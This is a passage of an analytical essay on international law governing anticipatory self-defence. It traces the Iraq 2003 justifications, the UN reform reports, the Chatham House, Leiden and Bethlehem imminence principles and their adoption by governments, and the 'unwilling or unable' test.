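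Resolution 1441 was ambiguous about whether using force required a further Security Council decision. It required the Council to meet and "consider" any further breach, but didn't say that the Council must decide anything, and France and Russia had tried and failed to add such a requirement. However, it also said that breaches would go to the Council "for assessment", which suggests that the Council was meant to judge their seriousness. Goldsmith advised that a further resolution would be "the safest legal course". None was adopted, and ten days after giving that advice he told Parliament that authority existed from the combined effect of the three resolutions, as the Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq* reports.

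Goldsmith was much firmer on self-defence. He accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack and that imminence may depend on the circumstances, for instance where the danger comes from nuclear weapons or from terrorists whom a state shelters. But he required "some degree of imminence". He told Blair that the Americans were arguing for a right to pre-empt future danger, and that if they meant more than a proportionate response to an imminent attack, no such doctrine "exists or is recognised in international law". His advice was confidential, so it was not a public statement of Britain's legal position, but it is still significant because his government was preparing to fight beside the United States and would have welcomed another legal basis for doing so.

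The United States also kept self-defence as a fallback argument. One sentence in Negroponte's letter calls the invasion necessary "to defend the United States and the international community", although it does not mention Article 51. *Armed Force in Iraq*, from the American Society of International Law, counts this as a separate justification. The administration was more explicit at home. Justice Department lawyers had relied on self-defence as well as the resolutions, and Bush told Congress that he could do the same. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the self-defence argument would have met the traditional tests, since Iraq had not attacked the United States and did not appear to pose an imminent threat in traditional military terms.

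Because the invading governments relied on Council resolutions, the invasion is poor evidence that states accept preventive self-defence as customary law. Opposition to the war does not show that states rejected the doctrine either. The United Nations' *Security Council Concludes Two-Day Debate on Military Action in Iraq* records that a broad majority of speakers thought the war unlawful, but a state could reach that view by rejecting the revival argument alone.

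### The Panel, the Secretary-General and the World Summit

The doctrine itself drew a more direct response at the United Nations. In September 2003, Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that states which reserved a right to act without the Security Council posed "a fundamental challenge" to the principles on which peace had rested since 1945. He then appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change. Gareth Evans, a member of the panel, describes its origins in *When is it right to fight?*.

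The Panel discussed self-defence in paragraphs 188 to 192 of its 2004 report. It called the wording of Article 51 restrictive, but said that under long-established law a threatened state may act if the attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the force is proportionate. It then asked whether a state could also act alone against a threat that was not imminent, such as a hostile government acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. The Panel acknowledged the argument that early action might do less harm, for example by avoiding a nuclear exchange. But it said that a state with good arguments and good evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, the Panel said, there would be, "by definition, time to pursue other strategies".

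That last step does not always follow. If a government can hide a weapon once it has built it, the final chance to destroy it may pass long before any attack is imminent, and a veto may prevent the Council from acting. The Panel urged states to make the Council work better, but that does not help a government facing a veto today. The Panel made a stronger argument in paragraph 191, that preventive action by single states was too dangerous to the global order for the law to accept: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." This argument applies even when there is no time to spare. On this reasoning, a threatened state may sometimes lose its best chance to act, but a world in which every state could judge for itself would be worse.

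The Panel said it did not favour "the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* reported that Washington had hoped for a broader reading and feared one limited to actual attacks, but the Panel adopted neither reading.

Annan (2005) adopted the same division in *In Larger Freedom*, a report on UN reform. He wrote that Article 51 "fully" covered imminent threats, while latent threats were a matter for the Security Council, which could use force preventively. He added that lawyers had "long recognized" the right to meet an imminent attack. This overstated how settled the law was. Two paragraphs earlier he had listed whether states had this right among the questions that deeply divided member states, and the International Court of Justice had declined to rule on it.

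Neither the Panel nor the Secretary-General could make law. At the World Summit in September 2005, governments declared the Charter's provisions "sufficient to address the full range of threats to international peace and security" in the United Nations' *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, known as the World Summit Outcome. Its passage on force does not mention imminence or preventive action, and it contains none of the criteria for authorising force that Annan had asked the Council to adopt. The word "sufficient" counts somewhat against a government that says the law must adapt to new weapons. But states that thought Article 51 required an actual attack could accept the wording, and so could the United States, by maintaining that Article 51 already allowed what it claimed.

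### The 2006 strategy

The Bush administration repeated the claim in its *National Security Strategy* of March 2006. The strategy expressed a "strong preference" for diplomacy, but said that the United States might use force before an attack even if the time and place were uncertain. It also said that the place of pre-emption in American strategy "remains the same". In 2002 the administration had called for the concept of imminence to change, but it now appealed to "long-standing principles of self defense", as if no change had been needed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) put the policy more bluntly, saying that Americans fought their enemies abroad "instead of waiting for them to arrive in our country".

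By then the administration also had to admit that its estimates of Iraq's weapons stockpiles had been wrong. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, conceded that "We need better intelligence", according to CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy*. The invasion did not formally rest on the doctrine, but the mistake matters to it because a state that acts long before an attack has little except intelligence estimates to rely on. The administration put much of the blame on Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president, who had bluffed about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. It said his refusal "to remove the ambiguity that he created" had forced the United States to act. Webster and the International Court of Justice had both placed the burden of proof on the state that used force. If ambiguity were enough to justify force, that burden would shift to the target, which would have to prove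 that it had no weapons to be safe from attack.

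## How did the Chatham House and Leiden groups define imminence?

The High-level Panel and the Secretary-General both accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but neither defined "imminent". Two groups of lawyers tried to define it. Chatham House, a research institute in London, published one group's principles in 2005, and the other group finished its recommendations on terrorism at Leiden University in the Netherlands in 2010. Both groups rejected preventive self-defence and held that a state may use force only when waiting any longer would leave it unable to stop the attack. Their test is much narrower than the American claim of 2002, but it makes the date of the attack less important than it used to be, and a government can use it to argue for striking early.

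### The Chatham House Principles

Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a senior fellow at Chatham House, led the first study. The institute sent a questionnaire to a small group of lawyers and international relations scholars in Britain, who met to discuss a paper based on the answers. Its staff then drafted the principles. The thirteen participants included Sir Michael Wood, then the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, and Sir Franklin Berman, who had previously held the post. Wilmshurst (2005) printed the individual answers with the principles in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, and warned that the principles did not necessarily represent every participant's views.

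Under the fourth principle, a state may act against a threatened attack only if the attack is imminent, which means that "any further delay" would leave the state unable to defend itself effectively. Other passages add conditions:

- the attacker must have both the intention and the capability to attack;
- the threat must be real and must endanger the state that acts, not only some other state;
- no peaceful alternative is likely to work;
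- the government must assess the facts in good faith, on grounds that others can examine, and publish its evidence as far as it reasonably can.

Wilmshurst wrote that, given contemporary threats, nobody can judge imminence "by reference to a temporal criterion only", a view later called the contextual reading. A government may also consider the gravity of the threatened attack, the attacker's weapons and past record, the victim's geography and whether the attack is likely to come without warning.

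Lubell gives the most careful explanation of how the gravity of an attack could make it more imminent. He argues that no government can be certain an attack will come, and that it may be reasonable to act on weaker evidence if the attack would be nuclear. In his example, a state that would normally want to be 95 per cent sure might act at 80 per cent. But those figures measure the state's confidence that a specific attack is coming, and the Bush administration's sliding scale did not require a specific attack.

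The published answers show that the test about delay came from Vaughan Lowe, an Oxford professor. He proposed that an attack is imminent if there is evidence that the enemy has planned it, has begun to prepare it and means to carry it out, and if further delay would probably leave the victim unable to defend itself. The final text keeps the part about delay almost word for word and deals with the attacker's intention under another principle, but it does not make planning or preparation a condition. It mentions advanced preparations only when describing what many lawyers require. The omission is significant because plans and preparations are the best evidence that an attack is coming and not merely possible.

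The drafters also left out a bolder proposal. Daniel Bethlehem, then director of a research centre for international law at Cambridge, had suggested that where the feared attack would be catastrophic, lawyers should begin to ask whether it was reasonably foreseeable instead of whether it was imminent. The principles reject any right to use force against threats that "have not yet crystallized". Wilmshurst argues that nobody could judge afterwards whether such a strike had been lawful, because the threat would never have taken shape. As it stands, this objection is slightly too broad, because any successful anticipatory strike also prevents the attack from happening. Others can judge such a strike from evidence of the enemy's plans and preparations, which is another reason to regret that the drafters did not require such evidence.

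### Terrorism and the Leiden recommendations

The Leiden project began in April 2007 with a conference that the Dutch foreign ministry supported. About thirty experts later divided into three working groups, and in April 2010 they presented their conclusions to the foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen. *Leiden Policy Recommendations on Counter-terrorism and International Law* (Schrijver and van den Herik, 2010) explains that each expert endorsed only the recommendations of their own group, so six experts endorsed the text on force. Wood co-chaired that group, and Wilmshurst was a member.

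Terrorism is a hard case for any test of imminence because terrorists depend on surprise. The Leiden group said that a state needs "a reasonable and objective basis" for expecting an attack, but may take into account that terrorists try to be unpredictable. A government with good evidence of a bomb plot could presumably act without knowing the day or the target. The American strategy of 2002 also allowed for uncertainty about time and place, but the Leiden group, unlike the strategy, wanted evidence that there would be an attack at all. Lubell similarly argues that the ordinary requirement of imminence works well enough when a state knows of a particular plot, but that no honest reading of "imminent" covers a state that fears only that terrorists will strike somewhere at some time.

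The Leiden group listed the immediacy of the attack first among the things to assess, followed by its nature and gravity, and then applied the same test of delay as Chatham House. It also set conditions that apply only to attacks by armed groups. Such an attack must be large-scale to give rise to self-defence, because the state where the armed group is based will suffer the bombing even though it may have done nothing wrong. A government may add together a series of attacks by the same group from the same territory when measuring scale. This is a version of the accumulation of events theory, on which the International Court of Justice had declined to rule.

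A threatened state must normally ask another state for consent before acting on its territory. Only "the most compelling emergency", a phrase that also appears in the Chatham House text, would justify striking first without consent. The Leiden group also thought that a state planning to use force against terrorists should normally go to the Security Council first, unless there was no time or the Council was plainly unable to act. Because "the facts do not speak for themselves", the state should explain itself publicly afterwards.

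### The last window of opportunity

The test of delay rests on an idea that lawyers call the "last window of opportunity". A state may act at the last moment when defence against a coming attack would still work, even if the attack is some time away. O'Meara finds this idea in both the Chatham House and Leiden texts, and in the work of several other scholars.

Suppose state B keeps its missiles in a depot that state A can bomb, but on Friday B will move them into a tunnel under a mountain, where A cannot reach them.

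Suppose A has obtained B's order to launch the missiles at A's capital in a month's time, B's crews have begun to prepare, and mediation has failed. On the temporal reading, A would have to wait until the launch was close, when it would be too late to stop it. Under the last window test, A may strike on Thursday. But if the tunnel would not be ready for three weeks, A could not strike this Thursday, even though it already had the order, and would have to use those weeks to look for an alternative to force.

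Now suppose that A has no evidence of an order or of preparations, only a long history of hostility with B. The missiles will still go into the tunnel on Friday, so Thursday is still A's last chance to destroy them, but nothing shows that it is A's last chance to stop an attack. If A may strike anyway, the test depends on what A is able to bomb rather than on what B is about to do. B could give A grounds to strike by sheltering its missiles, which is a sensible precaution for a country that expects an air raid, and A would have to strike sooner if its bombs were weaker.

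The wording of the test makes this slide easy because it depends on what a state would lose by waiting. Lubell asks which event a state must prevent in its last window. It might be an attack already in preparation, the enemy's acquisition of a weapon, or the moment when the weapon becomes too hard to destroy. Israel made an argument like the last of these in 1981, when it said it had to bomb the Osirak reactor before it began operating because of what would follow from hitting a working reactor. The window may well have been real, but the Security Council still condemned the strike. Similarly, the security scholar James Gow, one of the Chatham House participants, thought that using force to keep Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon would be self-defence, since a later stage would be too late. The principles do not adopt his view, but defenders of the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 made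 the same argument.

A more difficult case falls between the two versions of the example. Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer, whose article O'Meara discusses, would allow a state to act against a grave and highly probable attack that is still remote, if it will have no later opportunity. Lubell accepts the argument in theory but doubts that it could succeed in practice, because the further off an attack is, the more can happen to prevent it, and the harder it is to claim credibly that it is certain or that force is the only remedy. He is probably right about attacks that are years away. An attack a month away is harder to judge, and neither the Chatham House nor the Leiden text gives an outer limit.

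### Are the texts restrictive?

A fair reading of either the Chatham House or the Leiden text would rule out preventive force, and so would forbid A to strike in the second version of the example. The Leiden group required a basis for concluding that an attack will come, and Wilmshurst, writing for Chatham House, states that possessing weapons of mass destruction without hostile intent does not give other states a right of self-defence. But she adds that the difficulty of determining intent and "the catastrophic consequences of making an error" are relevant to whether an attack is imminent. She does not specify whether the error is failing to stop a nuclear attack or starting a needless war, so a government could cite its own ignorance of B's intentions as a reason to attack B.

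The texts are more generous on anticipatory force. Both treat the right to use it as existing law, although Wilmshurst acknowledges that not everyone accepts it, and both allow a state to act before an attack is close in time. Their requirement of good evidence is meant to compensate for this. But the test of delay fits into a sentence and is easy to quote by itself, while the evidence requirements are spread over several principles and pages of commentary.

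The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) was more cautious. It came from a larger committee, again chaired by Wood, with Lubell as rapporteur. The committee called the law on anticipatory self-defence "unsettled" and saw no clear majority on either side. It noted that a significant number of states, among them Pakistan, Mexico and Turkey, had opposed extending the right in time. It said only that there "may be reason to accept" force against "a specific imminent armed attack based on objectively verifiable indicators". The word "specific" imposes some of the limits that Lowe's conditions would have imposed, but the passage has no test of delay or list of factors. Under it, A plainly could not bomb the depot out of general suspicion, but the committee did not say whether an attack that B had ordered for next month would count as imminent.

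### What weight do they carry?

Scholars do not make international law, and the Statute of the International Court of Justice allows judges to use the writings of leading scholars only as a subsidiary means of determining it. Neither group claimed more authority than that. Chatham House offered its principles for discussion and invited comments, and the Leiden experts took part in a personal capacity. Wood was advising the British government while he was a member of the 2005 group, but his membership did not make its text a statement of British policy.

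The three texts are also less independent of one another than they look. Wood and Wilmshurst took part in all of them. When the International Law Association committee reported growing support for a right to meet imminent attacks, it cited the Chatham House Principles and, separately, the questionnaire answers of four people who had helped produce them. A later attempt at a manual, *Rules and Commentaries on Jus ad Bellum*, lists both documents among its forerunners. Naderi's warning about a "snowball effect" applies here, since counting the documents means counting some of the same people several times.

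Another obvious objection is that no one in either drafting group came from Asia, Africa or Latin America. States there would have to accept a looser standard before it could become general custom, and it might be used to justify force against them. All thirteen Chatham House participants worked in Britain, and the six who wrote Leiden's recommendations on force were two Britons, two Germans, an Italian and an American. The wider Leiden project included experts from South Africa and Argentina, but they sat in other groups. The International Law Association committee had 38 members, including two Brazilians, two Japanese, a Russian and a Korean, but nobody from China, India, Africa or the Middle East.

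Scholars do not represent their governments. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American member of the 2018 committee, rejects anticipatory self-defence altogether, as O'Meara notes. Still, the broadest of the three groups found the law unsettled, which is a reason not to treat agreement within the smaller groups as agreement among states. Governments can give an expert text more weight by adopting it, as Britain, the United States and Australia later did with a list of factors that Bethlehem published in 2012.

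## What did the Bethlehem principles change?

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, who had recently stepped down as the British Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, published a list of factors for judging whether an attack by an armed group is imminent. The list was short enough for a minister to read out in a speech, and by April 2017 the United States, Britain and Australia had all adopted it. The Chatham House and Leiden groups had said a state could act early only if it would have no later chance to defend itself, but Bethlehem made this one factor among several.

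### Why a government lawyer wrote them

Bethlehem succeeded Sir Michael Wood at the Foreign Office in 2006 and served until 2011. In 2012 he kept the word "imminent" and set out what a government should consider when applying it, rather than reviving the foreseeability test he had proposed during the Chatham House study.

*Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (Bethlehem, 2012) described two debates about force against armed groups, one among academics in journals and the other among government lawyers, "largely away from the public gaze". Bethlehem thought the academic debate had failed to give officials principles they could use when deciding on an operation. His sixteen principles drew on detailed discussions with lawyers from the foreign ministries, defence ministries and armed forces of several states with experience of such operations. He offered them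 to stimulate a wider debate and said they did not represent any state's settled view.

An insider's account of what government lawyers tell one another is useful evidence of what their states believe the law to be, but other governments cannot object to legal views they have never heard. Lawyers with operational experience also come mostly from states that carry out strikes rather than states that are struck. Agreement among these lawyers may therefore show only what a few powerful governments would like the law to permit.

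Ashley Deeks, an American scholar, reviewed the principles for Lawfare, a website on national security law. She found that they usefully separated the many issues involved, and said some would be familiar, such as the right to defend against attacks by armed groups. She also said that lawyers dispute almost every question in this field and that Bethlehem did not avoid any of them. His eighth principle deals with imminence.

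### The factors in Principle 8

Bethlehem wrote that imminence depends on "all relevant circumstances" and gave five examples. He did not rank them or say that a state must satisfy them all.

Only one factor, "the nature and immediacy of the threat", directly concerns how soon the attack will come, and Bethlehem combined timing with the kind of attack. This makes some sense because a suicide bomber gives less warning than an army. But a government may conclude that an attack is imminent even though it is not immediate.

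Another factor in Principle 8 is "the probability of an attack". Bethlehem set no minimum probability, so a government could cite the principle when it was much less confident of an attack than Lubell had in mind, if the other factors were strong enough.

A government may also ask whether the expected attack belongs to "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity". This resembles the accumulation of events theory, but Bethlehem used the pattern as evidence that another attack is coming, not to measure the gravity of past ones. A group that has bombed a city twice is more likely to do so again, but the pattern stays on the record indefinitely. Suzanne Raine, in *The rights and wrongs of self-defence* (Engelsberg Ideas), finds it hard to imagine a threat that is perpetually imminent, even between permanent enemies. She argues that if a military campaign has worked, the government can hardly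 claim that the danger is as close as before.

O'Meara points out that Bethlehem's reference to the likely scale of the attack, and the harm it would do if nobody acted to reduce it, can be read in two ways. Bethlehem may have meant only that the threatened violence must be serious enough to count as an armed attack, as the International Court of Justice required in *Nicaragua*. That reading would restrict when states can act. But if he meant that a worse attack counts as imminent sooner, he brought in a version of the sliding scale from the 2002 US National Security Strategy.

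The remaining factor is whether the state is likely to have other opportunities to defend itself effectively while doing less harm to bystanders. This is a weaker form of the "last window of opportunity" test, because the prospect of a later chance counts against imminence but other factors may outweigh it. Bethlehem kept the necessity requirement in a separate principle, which allows force only as a last resort. But the reference to bystanders is strange in a definition of imminence, because the risk to them does not affect how soon an attack will come.

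Governments have found the last sentence of Principle 8 the most useful. It allows a state to conclude that an attack is imminent without "specific evidence of where an attack will take place" or of its precise nature, provided that the state has "a reasonable and objective basis" for doing so. The Leiden group had made a similar concession for terrorist attacks. Bethlehem's concession is slightly narrower than the one in the 2002 strategy, which also covered uncertainty about the *time* of the attack. The proviso is circular, because it allows a state to call an attack imminent if it has good reason to think that the attack is imminent. It requires good evidence without specifying what that evidence has to prove.

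### A bomb-maker in the hills

Suppose an armed group based in the hills of state C has bombed railway stations in state A twice in the past year, killing about thirty people each time. C's government does not control the hills and has not answered A's requests for help. A learns that the group's bomb-maker has trained four recruits, who will leave in two days on false passports and will then be impossible to follow. A does not know the target, the date or the type of bomb. Tonight the bomb-maker and the recruits are alone in a farmhouse that A's drones can reach.

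In a variant of this case without the recruits, A knows of no plot. It knows only that the bomb-maker is alone in the farmhouse tonight and will return to a crowded town tomorrow.

| Factor in Principle 8 | With the recruits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and immediacy | A bombing, probably within weeks | No known attack in preparation |
| Probability | High | Likely at some time, on the group's record |
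| Continuing pattern | Yes | Yes |
| Likely scale | About thirty dead | About thirty dead, if an attack comes |
| Other opportunities | None once the recruits leave | Some, but with more bystanders nearby |

While the recruits are in the farmhouse, State A has a good case under Principle 8 for using force in self-defence, even though A does not know the attack's target. The Leiden group would probably have agreed, because A has solid grounds for expecting an attack and is about to lose its chance to stop it.

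The *Caroline* formula gives a less certain answer. Read literally, it forbids the strike, because the bombing may be weeks away, which leaves time for deliberation, and Webster would have wanted proof that watching the borders and guarding the stations would not work. But Webster applied the word "instant" to the *necessity of self-defence*, not to the attack. On that reading, A's claim may succeed because A has to act tonight or not at all, though A would still have to show that no other means would work.

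Without the recruits, A fails under any reading of the *Caroline* formula, since it knows of no attack that would make self-defence necessary tonight. The result under Principle 8 is less definite, because three of the five factors are much the same as before. A government lawyer could argue that the pattern of attacks, the likely deaths and the empty farmhouse together outweigh the lack of any known plot. Bethlehem's proviso ought to prevent this, since a record of bombings is a reasonable basis for expecting another attack some day, but not for calling one imminent. But whether it does depends on what "imminent" means, which the factors were supposed to settle.

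### The critics and Bethlehem's reply

The *American Journal of International Law*, which had published the principles, printed several responses in 2013. In one, Dapo Akande and Thomas Liefländer found that Bethlehem's treatment of necessity, imminence and proportionality left important questions open. The criticism most relevant here is that he conflated imminence with necessity. Whether a state can safely wait for another opportunity to act bears on whether it needs to use force, not on how close the attack is.

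However, they did not want to restore a strict time limit, since they would let a state use its last chance to stop a grave attack that was still remote. In passages quoted in Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, they explain that time would still matter because an attack that depends on a long chain of events is harder to predict, and because a state that has time should try peaceful means first. This position is coherent, and it is clearer than Bethlehem's because it relies explicitly on necessity alone. When a single list of factors covers both imminence and necessity, strong evidence on one can hide weak evidence on the other. In the second version of the bomb-maker case, A has excellent evidence that tonight is a good time to strike but hardly any that an attack is coming.

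Others doubted that the principles were needed. Mary Ellen O'Connell, who rejects anticipatory self-defence, replied that international law already had clear principles on force against armed groups, and regarded Bethlehem's as a dangerous departure from them. Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian lawyer, thought existing law was adequate if lawyers separated the question of whether a state is responsible for a group's attack from the question of whether the victim may defend itself against the group. Their objection somewhat weakens Bethlehem's claim that scholars had given officials nothing they could use. It is less persuasive on imminence, where the existing law consisted largely of a disputed formula from 1841.

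Wilmshurst and Wood compared Bethlehem's principles with the Chatham House and Leiden texts, which they had both helped to write. The comparison supports those who found Principle 8 too loose. The earlier groups had tied their list of circumstances to the test of delay, while Bethlehem kept a list but dropped the test. A court could ask a government why it did not wait another week, but it would be harder to say that the government had weighed five unranked factors wrongly.

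The sharpest criticism concerned the host state, where the armed group is based. In *The Nonconsenting Innocent State*, Dire Tladi, of South Africa's foreign ministry, attacked Principle 12, under which a state may sometimes strike an armed group without the host's consent because the host is unable to restrain it. Such a host has done nothing wrong, yet its territory is bombed without its agreement. In the example, C is too weak to police its own hills. A broad view of imminence makes C's position worse because A may act earlier and on less evidence, when C might still have had time to find help.

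In *Principles of Self-Defense*, Bethlehem (2013) replied briefly to his critics. He did not agree with much of what they had said, but was glad that the debate had become public. He cited studies of how states had behaved since the attacks of 2001, and an article by William Taft on the *Oil Platforms* judgment. He also emphasised that his principles were not meant to exclude human rights law where it applied. This is a substantial qualification because, outside an armed conflict, human rights law generally allows officials to kill only to protect life from an immediate danger. A might therefore have a right of self-defence under Bethlehem's principles and still have no right to kill the bomb-maker. The qualification limits whom A may kill but does not make the test of imminence any stricter.

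### From a journal to official policy

American officials had been moving in the same direction before Bethlehem published. In September 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said that other governments increasingly accepted "a more flexible understanding" of imminence for terrorist groups. In February 2013 NBC News disclosed a Justice Department white paper on killing American citizens who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda. The white paper argued that such a leader could pose an imminent threat without "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place in the immediate future. If he had recently taken part in activities that posed an imminent threat, and nothing suggested that he had given them up, his role in al-Qaeda's continuing campaign would support the conclusion that he still posed one.

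On that reasoning, A could kill the bomb-maker without knowing of any plot. The white paper went further than a careful reading of Principle 8 would allow, and it came close to requiring a suspect to prove that he had reformed. It dated from November 2011, almost a year before Bethlehem's article, so it cannot have drawn on that article. The private talks that Bethlehem described are a more likely source for both.

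The white paper is weaker evidence of the American view of self-defence than it may appear, because much of it concerned the constitutional rights of citizens. Lawfare's *The US Government Position on Imminence and Active Self-Defense* also notes a point made at the time by Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, that an attacker does not need to show imminence under the *jus ad bellum* if the host state consents to the strike. The article argues that neither Bush nor Obama had invented the flexible reading, and quotes a 1984 speech by George Shultz, President Reagan's Secretary of State. The speech shows that the policy was old, but it is much weaker evidence of the legal definition, because Shultz was speaking of the "moral right" of democracies to defend themselves.

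The United States openly adopted Bethlehem's wording on 1 April 2016, when Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser, spoke to the American Society of International Law about the campaign against Islamic State. Egan listed the same five factors in almost the same words, and repeated Bethlehem's statement that an attack can be imminent even without specific evidence of where it will take place. He said that most American strikes on al-Qaeda and Islamic State had the host state's consent, so the question of imminence arose only for the others, such as those in Syria.

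Egan also said that once a state has lawfully used force in self-defence against an armed group, it need not show that an attack is imminent before each later strike, as long as hostilities continue. This claim, which lawyers call the ongoing armed conflict theory, may matter more in practice. Under it, a government has to satisfy Principle 8 only once, at the beginning, and A's right to kill the bomb-maker would depend on whether its conflict with his group had ended.

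In December 2016, weeks before Obama left office, the White House included the factors in a report on the legal and policy frameworks for American military operations. O'Meara reads the report's requirement of an imminent attack as an implicit retreat from the preventive self-defence claimed in 2002. That seems a fair reading, although the administration did not expressly renounce that claim.

Jeremy Wright, the British Attorney General, endorsed Bethlehem's factors in a speech in London on 11 January 2017. He also rejected preventive self-defence and implied that Canada and New Zealand might share the British view, though neither has said so publicly. Wright said the *Caroline* formula described an attack that was "instant" and "overwhelming", but as O'Meara points out, Webster had applied those words to the necessity of self-defence. The error made the tradition sound more concerned with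 the timing of attacks than it was, but did not affect the British test, which relied on those factors.

George Brandis, the Australian Attorney-General, also adopted Bethlehem's factors in a speech at the University of Queensland on 11 April 2017. But he added that a state may act when its enemy is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the state would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. This restores much of what Principle 8 had left out. Under the Australian formula, A could strike while the recruits were in the farmhouse but not when the bomb-maker was there alone, unless A had other evidence that he was committed to an attack.

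According to O'Meara, the three countries were the first to take such a broad and detailed public position on imminence. In their speeches, the governments presented a scholar's proposal as their own view of the law, but they did not fill its main gaps. None explained how to weigh the five factors against one another. It also remained unclear whether the factors applied to attacks by states, because Bethlehem had written only about armed groups but the wording of the factors does not limit them to such groups.

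### Was it the Bush doctrine under another name?

Egan's speech started an argument among American lawyers, which Bethlehem joined. Deeks opened it with a commentary on the speech for Lawfare. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department (not the Lord Goldsmith who advised Tony Blair), then made a much stronger claim. He wrote in Time that Egan had announced the "official embrace of the same preemption doctrine that justified the invasion of Iraq". In *Obama's Embrace of Bush's Preemption Doctrine* (2016), he said that Egan had adopted the doctrine "in all but name", because both administrations wanted a more flexible idea of imminence to deal with new kinds of enemies. He had made a similar comparison in *Bush v. Obama on "Imminence"* (2011).

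Bethlehem replied in Lawfare's *Not By Any Other Name*. His main point, as Jack Goldsmith (2016) quotes it in *Sometimes a Name is Only a Name*, was that the Bush administration had "invented new language", and so had signalled a deliberate move away from the established law. Egan, by contrast, presented his factors as an application of that law. Goldsmith thought this a difference of labels. Bethlehem was right that how a state describes its claim matters, since other governments can more easily resist an open demand for new law. But for the same reason, a gradual change presented as existing law is harder to notice and oppose.

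Marty Lederman, who had served in Obama's Justice Department, defended Egan on different grounds in Just Security. He argued that the Bush administration had claimed a right of "first use" of force against an enemy that had not yet attacked the United States, before any threat had fully formed. His best evidence is an October 2002 opinion in which Justice Department lawyers concluded that the president could lawfully attack Iraq even if the probability of an Iraqi attack with weapons of mass destruction were "relatively low", and even without information that a particular opportunity to prevent one was about to pass. Lederman said that Obama, by contrast, had used force in self-defence against groups that had already shown both the will and the capacity to attack.

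Jack Goldsmith (2016), in *More on Obama v. Bush on Preemption*, offered the American strikes of September 2014 on the Khorasan Group in Syria as a counter-example. Lederman counted the group as members of al-Qaeda, which had been attacking the United States for years, and cited reports that they were close to carrying out another attack. If he was right, the strikes were not a first use of force. The campaign against Islamic State is a better example for Goldsmith, because the United States said it was defending itself as well as Iraq, and Lederman conceded that Islamic State had not yet carried out an armed attack specifically against the United States. Lederman thought the claim of self-defence provocative but reasonable, because the group had attacked several of America's allies and had killed American captives.

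Lederman was right that the doctrines differ. Egan's test requires a government to have an objective basis for believing that an attack is imminent, and the lawyers of 2002 were prepared to do without one. Jack Goldsmith's reference to Iraq was also imprecise, since the formal case for the invasion rested mainly on Security Council resolutions. But Lederman's distinction describes Obama's use of force more accurately than it describes the legal test. Principle 8 does not require an earlier attack, and Egan did not say whether the United States needed one before it struck. A later administration could apply the same five factors without Obama's restraint. Jack Goldsmith expected later presidents to rely on Egan's version, and in 2026 American government lawyers cited Bethlehem's work to defend an attack on a state, Iran.

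## What does the "unwilling or unable" test add?

Bethlehem's factors help a government decide when it may act against an armed group, but not where. Such a group usually operates from the territory of a state that has not itself attacked anyone. Under the "unwilling or unable" test, a state defending itself against the group may strike it there without the host state's consent if the host will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on this test in September 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. Some of its allies did the same but most did not, and lawyers still disagree about whether the test is law.

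A state can satisfy the test without satisfying imminence, or the reverse, although people often merge the two. In the example of the bomb-maker in the hills of state C, suppose his four recruits are about to leave, but C has police nearby who are ready to arrest them tonight. An attack is imminent, but A is not allowed to strike because C can stop it. Suppose instead that C has no police in the hills and A knows of no plot. C is plainly unable to act, but A has no imminent attack to prevent.

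### How the test works

Deeks (2012), in *Unwilling or Unable*, derives the test from the requirement of necessity. Foreign force is unnecessary if the host's own police or army can stop the group. The test has four steps:

1. An armed group has attacked the victim state or, on a wider view, is about to.
2. The host state does not consent to the victim's use of force. If it does consent, the victim does not need the test.
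3. The victim finds that the host is unwilling or unable to stop the group. If the host is both willing and able, the victim must leave the task to it.
4. The victim uses only the force it needs to stop the group, and directs that force at the group rather than the host.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. Deeks found that states and scholars had used the phrase for decades but hardly discussed what it required. For example, a host may need several days when the victim thinks it has only one, or may be able to arrest three-quarters of the group but have no legal basis for acting against the rest. She proposed that the victim seek the host's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the group and give it time to do so. The victim should also reasonably assess the host's control over the area, the measures it offers to take and its past conduct.

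These were proposals for improving the test, and states have not always acted in line with them. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, the United States gave Pakistan no notice, because officials feared that a warning would compromise the raid.

### From neutral states to armed groups

Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war and states that stay out of it. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a state at war may not move troops across neutral territory, and the neutral must use the means it has to stop them. A neutral that tries and fails breaks no rule, but the other side may then attack the intruders on the neutral's soil. Vattel wrote in 1758 that a neighbour who lets a beaten army recover for a fresh attack "warrants me in pursuing them into his territory". American, British and Canadian military manuals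 contain a version of this rule.

On her account, governments later applied the same reasoning to armed groups in peacetime, and the *Caroline* affair was an early case. Britain argued that the United States could not or would not stop the insurgents using its territory. The Americans replied that they were enforcing their neutrality laws, which forbade citizens to join other countries' wars. Lawyers remember the affair for what Webster wrote about timing, but the two governments also disagreed about whether the United States was doing enough to stop the insurgents.

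In *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, 2011), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objected that neutrality law might show why the test would be a good rule, but not that it is already law. The analogy is also imperfect, because neutrality law applies when two other states are at war, while C and its neighbours may all be at peace until A's aircraft arrive.

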